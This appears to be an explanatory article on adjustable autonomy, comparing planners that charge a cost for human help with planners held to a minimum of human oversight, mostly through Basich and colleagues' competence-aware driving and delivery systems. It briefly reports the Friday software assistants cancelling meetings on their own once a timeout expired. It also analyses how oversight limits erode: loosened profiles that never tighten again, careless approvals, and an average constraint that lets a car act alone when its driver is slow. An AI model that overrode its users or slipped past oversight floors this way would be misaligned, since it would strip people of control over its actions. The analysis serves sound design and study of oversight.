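# Human oversight in autonomous systems: a cost to minimise or a required minimum?

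## What is the difference between charging for human help and requiring it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its actions without a person directing each step. Most such systems still rely on people some of the time. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: a car that asks its driver to take over when the lane markings disappear, and a space rover that halts when a wheel meets unexpected resistance, then waits for a new plan from its command centre. Any such system needs a rule for when to involve a person. Researchers call this subject adjustable autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines it as a system varying its own autonomy as it runs, passing control of a decision to someone else at key moments. The human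 authority is the person who may approve, refuse, override or take over the system's actions.

Designers can write the rule for involving people in two broad ways. They can assign a cost to each use of a person's time or effort, called the human cost, and let a planning program work out how much help is worth having. Or they can set an oversight floor, a minimum of human involvement that the system must meet in certain situations, whatever its own estimates. Some systems combine the two. On an ordinary day, a system with a human cost and one with a floor may behave identically. They differ when the planner estimates that asking would waste the person's time but the floor requires it.

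### The parked truck

The running example in *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference. A self-driving car with a human driver aboard comes up behind a parked truck that blocks its lane. To pass, the car must drive through the oncoming lane, but it cannot detect oncoming vehicles from behind the truck. It can stop, which lets traffic go by or gives the truck time to move off. It can edge out far enough to see, without risking a crash. Or it can go, which begins the pass.

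Each manoeuvre can happen at one of four levels of autonomy, which are modes of operation defined by the human involvement they require.

| Level | What the person does | Behind the truck |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Controls the vehicle | The driver steers round the truck by hand |
| Verified autonomy | Approves each manoeuvre before it starts | The car proposes to pull out and stays put until the driver says yes or presses a button |
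| Supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take over | The car pulls out while the driver watches, and the driver can brake or steer at any moment |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing is required | The car pulls out whether or not the driver is looking |

The level of autonomy is set for each manoeuvre in each situation, so the same car can drive unsupervised on an empty highway and need approval behind the truck. Basich and colleagues expect human involvement to become less of a burden as the level rises, but they do not require this. For example, a driver who distrusts the car might grab the wheel so often while supervising it that approving each manoeuvre beforehand would have been less work.

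### What the planner minimises

The planner is the part of the software that chooses actions by looking ahead. A **state** is its description of the situation at one moment. In a simulation of the truck problem, Basich and colleagues built the state from the car's position, the position of any oncoming vehicle (or that this is unknown), and whether that vehicle has given way. An **action** is something the car can do in a state. Each action here combines a manoeuvre with a level of autonomy, so "go, with approval" and "go, unsupervised" count as different actions. A **cost** is a number assigned to taking an action in a state, and it can represent time, fuel, annoyance or a wrecked car. A **policy** is a rule that gives the action for every state the car might meet. A **constraint** rules out certain actions in certain states, and therefore every policy that would use them there.

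The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost between the start and the goal. Leaving out some detail, the total from a state *s* is:

V(s) = C(s, a) + ρ(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

Here *a* is the action that the policy gives in state *s*, C is the cost of the task itself, and ρ (rho) is the human cost. T is the probability that the action leads to the next state *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The total is the cost of this step, plus the cost of the person's part in it, plus the average cost of the rest of the journey. The full model also adds a cost for operating at a given level at all, such as the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator to become free.

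Two of these terms represent the danger of crossing. A crash has a very high cost, and T contains the probability of one. If that probability is wrong, everything the planner calculates from it will be wrong too, and nothing in the formula will reveal the error.

### One truck, two designs

In a simulation of town driving, Basich and colleagues set the human cost at 10 when the driver takes the wheel, 2 when the driver approves a manoeuvre, 1 when the driver supervises and 0 when the car operates unsupervised. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crash costs 1,000 and that an alert driver, whose approval costs 2, would refuse every crossing that would otherwise end in a crash.

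Under the charging design, the car compares a penalty of 2 for asking the driver with 1,000 times its estimated chance of a crash, so it asks when that chance is above one in 500. On a clear afternoon the estimate might be one in 2,000. The expected crash penalty for crossing alone is then 0.5, and the car goes without asking. In fog the estimate might be one in 100, which raises the expected penalty to 10, so the car asks without needing a separate rule for fog. If the driver is slow to answer, the delay adds to the penalty for asking, and the car asks only when the chance of a crash is higher.

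The requiring design removes "go, unsupervised" from the list of actions in any state where going would take the car over the line. The planner still minimises cost over the remaining actions, which are asking, handing over the wheel and sitting behind the truck. On the clear afternoon it asks, although by its own figures this is 1.5 worse than going unsupervised. If those figures are right, the same loss recurs at every parked truck. If the true chance of a crash was one in 100, because of something the sensors missed, asking saved 8.

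A rule that a person must be involved also has to specify the kind of involvement, which may need to change with the situation. In their 2020 version of the problem, Basich and colleagues required explicit permission or manual driving before the car entered the oncoming lane. Once it was in the lane, they required supervision or manual driving instead, since a car halfway past a truck cannot safely stop and wait for an answer. Their 2022 simulation dropped the approval level on the grounds that prompting a driver before every second-to-second move may be impractical or even dangerous.

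Both versions are competence-aware systems, planners that learn from human feedback which level of autonomy has the lowest cost in each situation. Each has a cost for human help and a table of permitted autonomy levels, called the autonomy profile and written κ (kappa), so one piece of software can both charge for help and require it. The difference in any given state is whether the costs or the table determines if the system acts alone.

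### A cost, a penalty and a ban

Three devices are easy to mix up here, since all of them change how often a person gets involved.

A **cost on human involvement** adds to the car's total cost whenever the person does something. Raising it makes the car ask for help less often. If approval costs 20 instead of 2, the risk threshold for asking rises from one in 500 to one in 50, and the car crosses without asking even in the fog.

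A **penalty on acting without a person** is a cost added whenever the car does something alone, and raising it makes the car ask more often. Suppose approval costs 2 again and every unsupervised crossing carries a penalty of 5. Crossing alone now costs at least 5, so the car asks every time, and an observer might well conclude that somebody had forbidden it to cross alone. Then the driver gets drowsy and slow to answer, and the wait adds 8 to the cost of asking, bringing it to 10. Crossing alone on the clear afternoon costs 5.5, so the car crosses without asking.

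A **ban on acting without a person** has no number in it, so the car is never allowed to make the crossing unsupervised, however slow the driver is. It waits until somebody approves the crossing or takes the wheel. The crossing itself is still permitted as long as a person is involved.

Bans can also limit human control. Basich and colleagues give the example of an ethical constraint that forbids the car from handing control to a driver who is drowsy or otherwise unfit. If a strict rule also requires a person to approve or drive, the car behind the truck may have no option except to stay there. Their other examples are a legal ban on autonomous driving in school zones, a technical constraint for snow that interferes with the sensors, and tentative limits that the system may outgrow as it learns.

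### Why a designer would want each

Charging for help makes sense because people are scarce and get tired. The human cost in Basich and colleagues' model includes stress, exertion and the other things a person could have been doing. For example, making a left turn by hand is more demanding than watching the car make one. They note that the real cost depends on history, since people get tired after repeated takeovers and frustrated when the system keeps switching between levels of autonomy. A request may also bring no help, because an interrupted user may be unable to make a decision or communicate it, as Scerri and colleagues point out. If a rule calls the driver for every parked truck on a long delivery round, it uses up attention in clear weather that the driver may need later in fog.

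A requirement is attractive because the planner's model can be wrong or incomplete. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that even developers who try to be cautious can overestimate a system's competence from early tests. Some hazards are also missing from the model, and they give the examples of black ice that a robot's sensors cannot perceive and a nearby obstacle in dense fog. A constraint lets the system respect a limit based on human knowledge without representing the reason for it. This matters most when nobody can undo the error. If a car stops too often, its designers have many chances to correct the estimate, but a head-on collision reveals the error only after serious harm.

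Both arguments need qualifying. The requirement helps only if the person notices what the car missed, and a driver stuck behind the same truck may see no more of the oncoming lane than the car does. A requirement also still depends on estimates. Basich and colleagues advise designers to restrict the system more where the expected cost of failure is high, as with pedestrians or poor visibility, and less where it is low, as in highway driving. The designer has to estimate that cost in advance for whole classes of situation, whereas the planner would estimate it on the spot for one.

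### The question before self-driving cars

The idea of levels is usually traced to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of underwater robots in 1978. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the condensed form of their ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that acts autonomously and ignores the human. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is close to verified autonomy. At step six, the human has a limited time to veto.

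Johnson and colleagues criticise later researchers for applying the scale to whole systems and teams, when Sheridan and Verplank had designed it for a single decision step. They also doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that only lists the options sits low on the scale, yet it has considerable power if the person has no other way of knowing what the options are. Attaching a level to each action in each state, as in the truck example, addresses the objection about scope but does less to address the one about order.

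No level of autonomy fixed in advance could suit every situation, so researchers turned to systems that adjust as they run. Scerri and colleagues list several rules already in use for handing over a decision. One transfers control whenever the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of acting alone, which is essentially the charging design. Others transfer it whenever uncertainty is high, or whenever a mistake could cause significant harm, and these are closer to a required minimum. In *Human Directability of Agents*, Myers and Morley (2001) let a supervisor set policies (their term for standing instructions) that limit how far software agents decide without human intervention.

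Scerri and colleagues' system shows why someone might want both. From June to December 2000, ten people in a research group in California used software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled their meetings, ordered meals and put them forward to give talks. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user. After asking, it would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues waited in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted on its own. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and a third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

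The learned rules had no explicit cost for a wrong decision or for other people's time, so their failures don't count against assigning costs in general. The planner that replaced them assigned costs to both, and to interrupting the user, with a message to a mobile phone costing more than a dialog box on a workstation. It worked well enough to run around the clock for months. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers added constraints that a user could set directly. One example forbade Friday to act alone five minutes before a meeting if the other attendees already had information about whether the user would come. The planner then had to choose the best policy that obeyed the constraints. For rescheduling, the designers made the cost of a fourth delay infinite, which is halfway between an ordinary cost and a ban.

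Assistants built on language models raise much the same problem again. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe one that manages a user's calendar and email. It may be acceptable for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. If it asks about everything, it stops being useful. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can treat the level of autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

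## How does a planner that counts human help as a cost decide when to ask?

Feng and colleagues let the developer choose the level of autonomy, whereas the planner in a competence-aware system (CAS) chooses it for each manoeuvre. The planner estimates the cost of each level, including the person's effort, and picks the lowest-cost level that the autonomy profile allows. Most of the difficulty is in predicting what the person will do, because a level's cost will be much higher than it first seemed if the driver keeps grabbing the wheel.

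### Predicting the person

Basich and colleagues build a CAS from three models. The domain model describes the states, actions, costs C and probabilities T of the task without the person. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy, specifies where the system may use them, and gives each level a running cost μ (mu), such as the extra energy a robot uses for sharper sensing. The feedback model describes the person through the human cost ρ and two predictions. The feedback profile λ (lambda) gives the probability of each signal the person may send: approval, refusal, override or nothing. The human transition function τ (tau) gives the probability of each state that could result once the person takes control.

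Designers write the domain model beforehand. The basic system never revises it, but does learn λ and τ as it operates. Each human response becomes a labelled example, such as "left turn, pedestrian present, supervised: override", and a standard machine-learning method generalises from these examples to other states. At the start, the system treats every signal as equally likely. The signals are deliberately crude so that their meaning stays clear. A touch on the brake and an emergency swerve can both count as an override, and Basich and colleagues leave degrees of severity to future work.

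The state also records the level at which the car made its last move, because a driver who is already supervising may understand better what the car is doing and so be less likely to override it. Recording this level also lets designers add a small penalty for each change of level to reduce switching back and forth.

The planner then adds up the three kinds of cost for an action *a* at level *l*, each with its own weight:

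cost = w₁ · C(s, a) + w₂ · μ(s, a, l) + w₃ · ρ(s, a, l)

The weights determine how much extra time the planner will accept to spare the driver effort. If w₃ doubles, the planner will accept a longer detour to spare the driver a difficult junction. A designer who doesn't want to trade time against effort in this way could cap human effort instead. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that may ask for the driver's input when necessary, but for no more than 10% of the expected driving time. Basich and colleagues say that their model could include such limits with some changes, but that the properties they prove for the weighted sum might no longer hold.

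Costs are only half of the calculation, since the planner also needs to know where each choice leads. The level of autonomy changes this too:

| Level | Signals the person can send | Probability of reaching state s′ |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | None | τ(s′) |
| Verified autonomy | Approval or refusal | λ(approval) · T(s′), plus λ(refusal) if s′ is the present state |
| Supervised autonomy | Override or nothing | λ(nothing) · T(s′) + λ(override) · τ(s′) |
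| Unsupervised autonomy | Override or nothing, with overrides rare or impossible | The same formula, which reduces to T(s′) if overrides are impossible |

If the driver refuses an action, the car stays where it was, and if the driver overrides it, the car goes where the driver steers. If the driver says nothing, the car proceeds according to T, so a danger the driver misses affects the calculation only if T already includes it.

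The first column of the table needs at least one level that always lets the system reach its goal. Basich and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample, a system whose only level is to ask first. If the person refuses every request, the system never leaves its starting state, so no plan can reach the goal. Adding full human control as a level solves this, though possibly at a high cost.

### When handing over becomes cheaper

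Basich and colleagues' navigation simulation uses the same human costs as for the parked truck: 10 when the person drives, 2 for an approval, 1 for supervision and 0 for unsupervised driving. It also assigns a cost of 3 to a refusal and 10 to an override.

Suppose the car is about to turn left at an intersection. In this simulation, a turn costs 10 and always succeeds. If an override ends in the same turn, the cost of the turn is the same under human control and under supervision, and it drops out of the comparison. If *p* is the probability that a supervising driver overrides the turn, the remaining costs are:

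human control = 10

supervision = 1 + 10p

The planner hands over control only when p, the probability that the driver will override it, exceeds 0.9. Human control costs 10, while supervision costs 1 plus the override penalty of 10 multiplied by p. Supervision therefore costs 4 at p = 0.3 and 9 at p = 0.8, so the planner still starts the turn itself even if the driver takes the wheel at eight turns out of ten. The threshold is the cost of human control minus the base cost of supervision, divided by the override penalty, and it can shift substantially if a designer changes any of these numbers. With an override penalty of 30, the planner would hand over whenever p was above 0.3.

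Asking for approval does badly with these figures. A request costs 2, and a refusal, which has probability *q*, adds 3 and forces the system to do something else. If it then hands over the wheel, at a cost of 10, the expected cost of asking is 2 + 13*q*. This is higher than the 1 + 10*p* for supervision whenever people refuse as often as they would override, so a planner that may choose supervision has no reason to ask first. This result assumes that an override has a fixed cost. Where a driver might brake too late, stopping the manoeuvre halfway is far worse than refusing it beforehand, and the designer would have to put that difference into the domain model.

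Supervision also has no advantage when the person is fully predictable. If the driver always overrides a certain turn, p is 1 and supervision has a cost of 11, compared with 10 for handing over. If the driver never overrides it, supervision has a cost of 1, compared with 0 for driving unsupervised. Basich and colleagues note that in their simulations neither verified nor supervised autonomy is ever optimal for a planner with a perfect model of the person. These intermediate levels are useful while the system is still learning how the person will respond.

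Unsupervised driving has no human cost, so only harm represented in the domain model or a ban in the autonomy profile can count against it. The navigation model includes no cost for a collision, and every manoeuvre at an intersection succeeds with certainty, so on cost alone the planner would make every turn unsupervised. It would also overtake obstructions unsupervised. In the worst case, the car succeeds with probability 0.2. If a failed attempt only means trying again, the car needs five attempts on average, for a total cost of 5, while a driver who succeeds at once costs 11, with 1 for the manoeuvre and 10 for the effort. The autonomy profile keeps the driver involved at the start by ruling out unsupervised driving at intersections and around obstructions.

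In the parked-truck simulation, by contrast, the high cost of a crash already discourages the planner from pulling out blind.

### Competence and the convergence theorem

Basich and colleagues define the competence of a CAS, written χ (chi), as the cheapest level for an action in a state, given the person's real pattern of responses:

χ(s, a) = argmin over l of q*(s, (a, l); λ_H)

Here λ_H is the real pattern, and λ is the system's estimate of it. q* is the expected total cost of taking action *a* at level *l* now and minimising expected cost from then on. "Argmin" gives the level that minimises q*.

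Competence in this sense is a property of the car and the driver together. If a nervous driver replaces a relaxed one, the car's competence can fall without any change to its software. Basich and colleagues prefer this definition to an arbitrary performance threshold, and they accept that it makes a CAS only as competent as the person believes it to be. They note that a poorly informed person can limit a capable system. By the same definition, a driver who trusts the car too much raises its competence, unless the domain model contains the danger that the driver overlooks.

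A system is level-optimal in a state if it acts at its competence there. The convergence theorem says that a CAS will, in the limit of unlimited feedback, become level-optimal in every state, under these conditions:

- The person's responses are stationary, meaning that the same situation, manoeuvre and level always produce the same signals with the same probabilities. The person may make some mistakes, but gives the correct signal with at least a fixed probability. A driver who overrides readily in the morning and hardly at all when tired breaks this condition.
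- Every combination of state and action keeps coming up, so that the system never runs out of evidence about any of them.
- The system can reach the right level from the levels it is allowed at the start, moving between neighbouring levels, and the person would permit every level on the way.
- The system gets permission before trying a level that its profile forbids, and it stops experimenting once more feedback would be worth almost nothing.

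The proof relies mostly on the law of large numbers. With enough independent responses, the estimate λ approaches the real λ_H. New responses then stop changing which level appears to have the lowest cost, so their expected value falls towards zero and the system settles on the lowest-cost permitted level. Exploration eventually adds the right level to the permitted ones, because that level is reachable, and the system selects it.

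None of this limits how many responses the system needs. The theorem also guarantees only the lowest cost given what the person does, not safety. If a driver never objects to a dangerous manoeuvre and the domain model omits the danger, the system will converge on performing the manoeuvre alone. When Basich and colleagues extend the model, they exclude this case by assuming that the person understands the system well enough to stop it from attempting anything it cannot do, and that the transition probabilities are accurate wherever the person permits autonomy. Both assumptions are strong, and they are likely to fail together.

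Stationarity, the condition that a person's responses don't change over time, is the easiest to relax. Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to change as they get to know a system and then stabilise, which is enough for convergence in the limit. They suggest a training period for the person before deployment and agreed criteria for when to object.

### Simulated drives

Basich and colleagues tested the model in two driving simulations in 2022. In the navigation task, a car finds its way around a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. It takes account of pedestrians, blocked views and up to four other vehicles at an intersection, and of the number of lanes and any obstruction on a road. The person overseeing the car is simulated by a set of rules. For example, the person overrides a right turn if the view is blocked, a pedestrian is present and at least one other vehicle is waiting.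 Left turns and U-turns trigger an override more readily, and the person always objects to overtaking on a single-lane road.

Basich and colleagues varied how reliably the person followed these rules. Three of the simulated people gave the prescribed signal 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and random signals otherwise. A fourth began at 60% and improved by ten percentage points after every trip, to represent somebody learning what the car could do. With all four, the system became level-optimal in every state it could reach. The person at 80% gave roughly twice as many signals as the others. The improving person did about as well as the 90% and 100% ones because they reached full consistency after only four of the hundred trips. Basich and colleagues did not simulate a driver who became less attentive over time.

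For comparison, Basich and colleagues ran a planner without a CAS, which used only the domain model while the person watched and overrode it when necessary. On one fixed route, the CAS reduced both its expected cost and its average actual cost with fewer than 40 feedback signals, and it performed much better than the other planner. Over 100 random trips, the number of signals the other planner needed grew linearly because it could not learn from them. This is good evidence that predicting how the person will respond is worthwhile. It does not show how a CAS would compare with a planner that had to get approval at certain intersections, and no run could have recorded an accident.

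Between the first trip and the hundredth, the CAS also learned to shift its routes away from downtown Amherst and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads were common. A planner that counts human help as a cost can therefore ask for less of it by doing more on its own or by avoiding places where it would need help. A detour adds some travel time but doesn't require the car to attempt anything it does badly.

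The parked-truck simulation took more signals, slightly more than 100, all overrides, before the system was level-optimal in every state it could reach. The system started with only human control and supervision, and Basich and colleagues had made it harder for the car to qualify for unsupervised operation there. In both simulations, a software test replaced the person's consent to a new level. The test allowed unsupervised operation when the predicted chance of an override was below 0.15 in the navigation task and below 0.05 behind the truck.

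The system never encountered some states in the truck problem, so it received no feedback about them and did not become level-optimal there. The average cost of passing the truck still fell close to its best value, because the unvisited states did not affect it. This is reassuring if the aim is to minimise average cost, but less so if the concern is rare situations, where the system has the least evidence for its estimate of the person's response.

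### A system that hands over too often

So far, the simulated person had reacted only to things that the planner also represented, but real drivers react to other things too. Basich and colleagues describe a car waiting sensibly behind the truck while other vehicles queue behind the car. The queue doesn't affect whether passing is safe, so the designers left it out of the state. But the driver feels pressured by the queue and takes the wheel. Without a record of the queue, the system cannot identify why the driver overrides it only some of the time.

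Data from a prototype vehicle suggest that this is a practical problem. Basich and colleagues recorded when two safety drivers braked or accelerated while supervising the car, and calculated how strongly each of three types of override correlated with each of eleven features in the car's model. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The strongest correlation was −0.549, for the second driver, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation in that type of override. For the first driver, the same feature and type of override had a correlation of only −0.168, and the strongest correlation was −0.399. For several combinations of feature and override type, the two drivers' correlations had opposite signs. Given these differences, a feedback profile learned from one driver would work badly for the other.

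Feedback that looks random can make a planner hand over far too readily. Suppose that passing the truck takes four supervised steps, each costing the driver 1, and that the driver seems to override 30% of the steps at random. An override costs 10, and the driver then finishes the manoeuvre. Ignoring the cost of the driving itself, supervision costs about 10.1 on average, while handing over at the beginning costs 10, so the planner hands over every time. But if the driver overrides only when there is a queue, the car could have passed without help whenever there was no queue.

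In the parked-truck simulation, the standard CAS learned to leave the driver in full control across much of the state space, including conditions in which the simulated person would have let the car proceed. It then stopped receiving signals, because a driver who is already in control has nothing to approve or override. A mistaken handover can therefore persist, because the system no longer receives the evidence that would correct it.

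The remedy of Basich and colleagues, iterative state-space refinement, searches for the features that the person appears to be using. The sensors usually supply more information than the planner can afford to include, because each new feature multiplies the number of states. Refinement adds features one group at a time, and only when they help to predict the person:

1. Find a state in which, for some action, the system has plenty of feedback but cannot predict any signal with confidence.
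2. Search the unused features for those that best separate the different responses.
3. Train a new feedback profile with each candidate, on part of the data.
4. Test the new profiles on the rest of the data, and keep the best one if it clearly improves on the old.
5. Add its features to the state and plan again.

The person does no extra work, because the procedure uses feedback that the system has already collected. Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually have no such confusing states left if its sensors supply every feature the person relies on, the person is consistent enough, and every situation keeps coming up.

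In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) tried an early version on a simulated robot delivering packages around a campus. The robot had to use crosswalks and open doors, but at first it considered only traffic at the crosswalks and whether a door was open. On a single repeated delivery, the standard system stayed below 40% level-optimality in the states it visited, while the system with refinement was more than 40 percentage points higher. The refined system still never learned what mattered at crosswalks, because the route included only one and the data did not vary enough.

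A year later, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, used random deliveries over 200 episodes. The simulated person's feedback depended on four features missing from the planner's model: the size of a door, whether it opened with a push, visibility at the crosswalk, and pedestrian traffic. The robot could not measure pedestrian traffic and had to infer it from the time of day. The researchers also planted misleading clues, such as a building where the colour of a door always matched its size. The system found all four features, and by the end its total number of feedback signals had begun to level off, while the standard system's kept growing at a constant rate.

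Overall level-optimality understates the difference. Both robots started at roughly 93%, because most places on the campus had no obstacle and they were already allowed to cross them alone. They still had to learn mostly about the few states with doors and crosswalks, where a mistake would matter.

In the 2022 driving simulations, Basich and colleagues used three types of human driver. The cautious driver took over in certain kinds of bad weather and darkness, the conscientious driver when the car was holding others up, and the rushed driver when the car waited too long. In the task where the car was behind a truck, the system with refinement reached or came close to full level-optimality in the states it visited, with fewer than 50 signals from each driver. In the navigation task, it added only features that the simulated drivers used.

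These results show that refinement can explain a person's behaviour, but not that the behaviour corresponds to danger. The simulated weather had no effect on how well the car drove, and the rushed driver sometimes objected to waiting that was safe. In both cases the system learned when this person would take over and adjusted its level of autonomy accordingly. This helps the system avoid annoying the person, but it helps discover hazards only to the extent that the person's overrides are responses to real danger.

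Refinement also cannot help with a feature that no sensor detects, but the person's intention may provide information about it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* shows that when hidden factors affect the outcome, a system may do better if it uses the action the person was about to choose as an input to its decision. For example, a driver who is about to brake may be reacting to something the car cannot perceive. Removing the driver to save on the cost of human help would also remove that information.

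### Physical trials and newer models

Trials of a CAS outside simulation have been small. Basich and colleagues tested the refinement method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, which had to travel between two corners of a building with several doors. The person would let it open push doors but not pull doors. On its first trip, the robot took the shortest path and had to request help with a pull door. It then added the type of door to its model and went through a push door first, but it still tried another pull door nearby because it had not yet established whether the problem was the type of door or that particular door. After another refusal, it chose a longer route with only push doors. The whole method worked on a physical machine, but the trial involved a single task and an obstacle that poses little danger.

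Basich and colleagues report that specifying a complete competence-aware system for real roads was difficult, even with expert knowledge. They also report that preliminary tests with the prototype car revealed the missing features that led them to refinement. All the feedback behind their published performance results came from software.

Later work has mostly relaxed assumptions about the person. The dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (May 2023) extends the CAS to situations the system can only partly observe, and to feedback that anticipates what the system is about to do. It also introduces a contextual version for several human operators whose condition changes, and shows that the original guarantees still hold. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) also cover the contextual version in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*.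 *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* classes their approach as robot-initiated, meaning the machine proposes the change in autonomy level. In that paper's own experiments, a human supervisor received the robot's assessment of its competence and decided whether to change the level.

A tired operator is a problem for any model with a fixed λ. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes including the operator's engagement in the state, so that the planner can account for how a request now will affect the operator's attention later. As engagement declines, the best plan might be to wait, seek confirmation or carry on alone. The short paper leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version.

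*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) instead bases the threshold for a takeover partly on the person's readiness to override. In its simplest form, the machine keeps control as long as the expected saving from human control is less than *H*/*p*, where *H* is a cost attached to the takeover and *p* is the person's propensity to override. If *p* drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the saving has to be four times as large before control changes hands. The machine therefore keeps control for longer with a tired or trusting operator than with an alert one. In a CAS, too, a driver who overrides less lowers the apparent cost of supervision, whether the reason is justified confidence or fatigue.

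An override in a CAS always gives the person control. *Flip-Team* (2026) instead models takeover attempts that may fail. In one numerical example with 40 time steps, the person controls the system better than the machine does, but at a higher cost. The best policy depends on the probability that an attempt succeeds. At 0.4, the person rarely tries to take over. At 0.7, the person takes over almost immediately, and at 0.9, overriding is the best choice in 32 of the 40 steps.

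*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a test of a related idea with human participants, though its system, BRACE, is not a CAS. BRACE continuously adjusts how much of the movement the AI controls, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Participants finished 26% faster with BRACE than when they set the level themselves, and their paths were 8.5% more efficient. The AI's share averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement, when its estimate of where the person wanted to go was least certain, and rose to 0.74 as that estimate became more certain. The share was highest near obstacles and in narrow passages, whereas the simulated car in Amherst learned to give the driver the wheel or take another road in similar places.

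## How can a minimum of human oversight be built into a planner?

A competence-aware system (CAS) already includes a minimum level of human oversight in its autonomy profile κ, which at first kept the simulated car in Amherst from making every turn unsupervised. The designer still has to choose that minimum and decide who may lower it.

### The floor inside a competence-aware system

For each action in each state, the profile gives the set of levels of autonomy that the system may use. The planner then looks for the policy

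π* = argmin over π in Π_κ of V^π(s₀)

Here Π_κ is the set of policies that never use a forbidden level, and V^π(s₀) is the expected total cost of policy π from the starting state. The planner excludes the forbidden levels before it compares any costs.

Basich and colleagues put four kinds of limit in the profile. Ethical, legal and technical limits stay fixed for as long as the system is in use, while tentative limits can change as it learns. The bans on autonomous driving in school zones and in snow guarantee a minimum of human oversight, but the ban on handing control to a drowsy driver does not. Under a tentative limit, the car might at first need approval to edge out from behind the truck when it has no view of the road, and later do so unsupervised if the person in the car accepts the risk.

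If the profile permits exactly one level for each action, planning is quick, but the planner may never be able to reach the optimal policy. If the profile permits everything, the optimal policy is always available, but planning takes longer and the car may act alone where nobody wanted it to. Basich and colleagues recommend something in between, with tighter limits where failure would do more harm. They also note that a system might not need a profile if the person always overrode forbidden actions. The operator, rather than the designers, would then have to prevent violations.

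The minimum level of oversight may also have to change within a single manoeuvre, because a request for approval protects people only while it is safe to wait for an answer. In the 2020 version of the car, the profile replaces approval with supervision once the car is in the oncoming lane. By then an oncoming vehicle may be too close to stop, and a following vehicle may have filled the gap behind the truck, so the car can neither wait nor move back.

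Basich and colleagues report that these limits did not last, and that by the end of training the best policy the car had learned was to pass the obstacle entirely unsupervised. The procedure for loosening a profile therefore matters as much as the initial settings.

### Asking before using a higher level

A CAS loosens its profile through gated exploration, which works as follows for a given action in a given state:

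1. The system picks a level at random from those it may already use and their immediate neighbours, favouring levels with a low expected cost.
2. If the profile already permits that level, nothing changes.
3. If it does not, the system asks the human authority for permission to use the level.
4. If the person agrees, the system adds the level to the profile. Otherwise the profile stays as it was.

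For example, a car that may pass obstacles only with a driver involved might learn that the driver hardly ever overrides it in daylight, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. It then asks whether it may pass unsupervised under those conditions. Approval of this request covers every later manoeuvre of the same kind, whereas approval under verified autonomy covers only one manoeuvre.

Basich and colleagues prove that gated exploration keeps a system "level-safe". Let κ_H(s, a) be the set of levels that the human authority would allow for action *a* in state *s*. A system is level-safe if

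κ(s, a) ⊆ κ_H(s, a) for every state and action,

so that it can never use a level the person would not allow. The proof is short. Suppose the initial profile is level-safe. The profile can grow only when the person agrees to a new level, and the person agrees only to levels in κ_H. Each addition therefore comes from κ_H, and the profile remains inside it however long the system runs.

The guarantee depends entirely on how Basich and colleagues define κ_H, which contains every level that the person will allow with a probability above zero. If a driver would refuse unsupervised passing 99 times out of 100 but would once agree without thinking, that level still belongs to κ_H, and the system remains level-safe after the careless approval. Neither the definition nor the proof includes the probability of a crash. "Level-safe" means only that the human authority would authorise the level. Whether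 the authorisation was wise depends on how reliable the person's approvals are.

Gated exploration also has no step that removes a level, so a mistaken approval stays in the profile. Overrides can still make the planner less likely to choose a level, but in the 2020 model nobody can override an unsupervised action, so overrides can't provide evidence against it. The procedure also doesn't distinguish between levels left out because the designers were cautious and levels forbidden by law. A designer would have to lock the fixed limits separately, or a driver could remove the school-zone limit by approving a request.

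One safeguard is to narrow what each approval covers. In the 2020 simulation, permission to edge out with an oncoming vehicle at one distance did not change the car's expectations at any other distance, though the car could apply what it learned to other single-lane roads. Narrow approvals limit the damage from a careless answer, but they require more questions.

### A limit on the average

The planning problem described so far is a version of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of states, actions, probabilities and costs. A constrained MDP adds a second quantity and sets a limit on its expected total:

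minimise E[Σ C] subject to E[Σ D] ≤ d

E is the average over possible outcomes, and C is the ordinary cost. To set a minimum of oversight, a designer could let D equal 1 whenever the car crosses into the oncoming lane unsupervised, and 0 otherwise. Setting *d* to 0.1 would then allow an average of one such crossing per ten trips.

If the model's probabilities are right, the limit is guaranteed to hold across many trips taken together, but not for any particular trip or truck. If every trip involves one parked truck, the planner can meet the limit by crossing alone at random one time in ten. If conditions vary, it will tend to cross alone when asking carries the largest penalty, for example when the driver is slow to respond, which may be when the designer most wanted someone to be paying attention.

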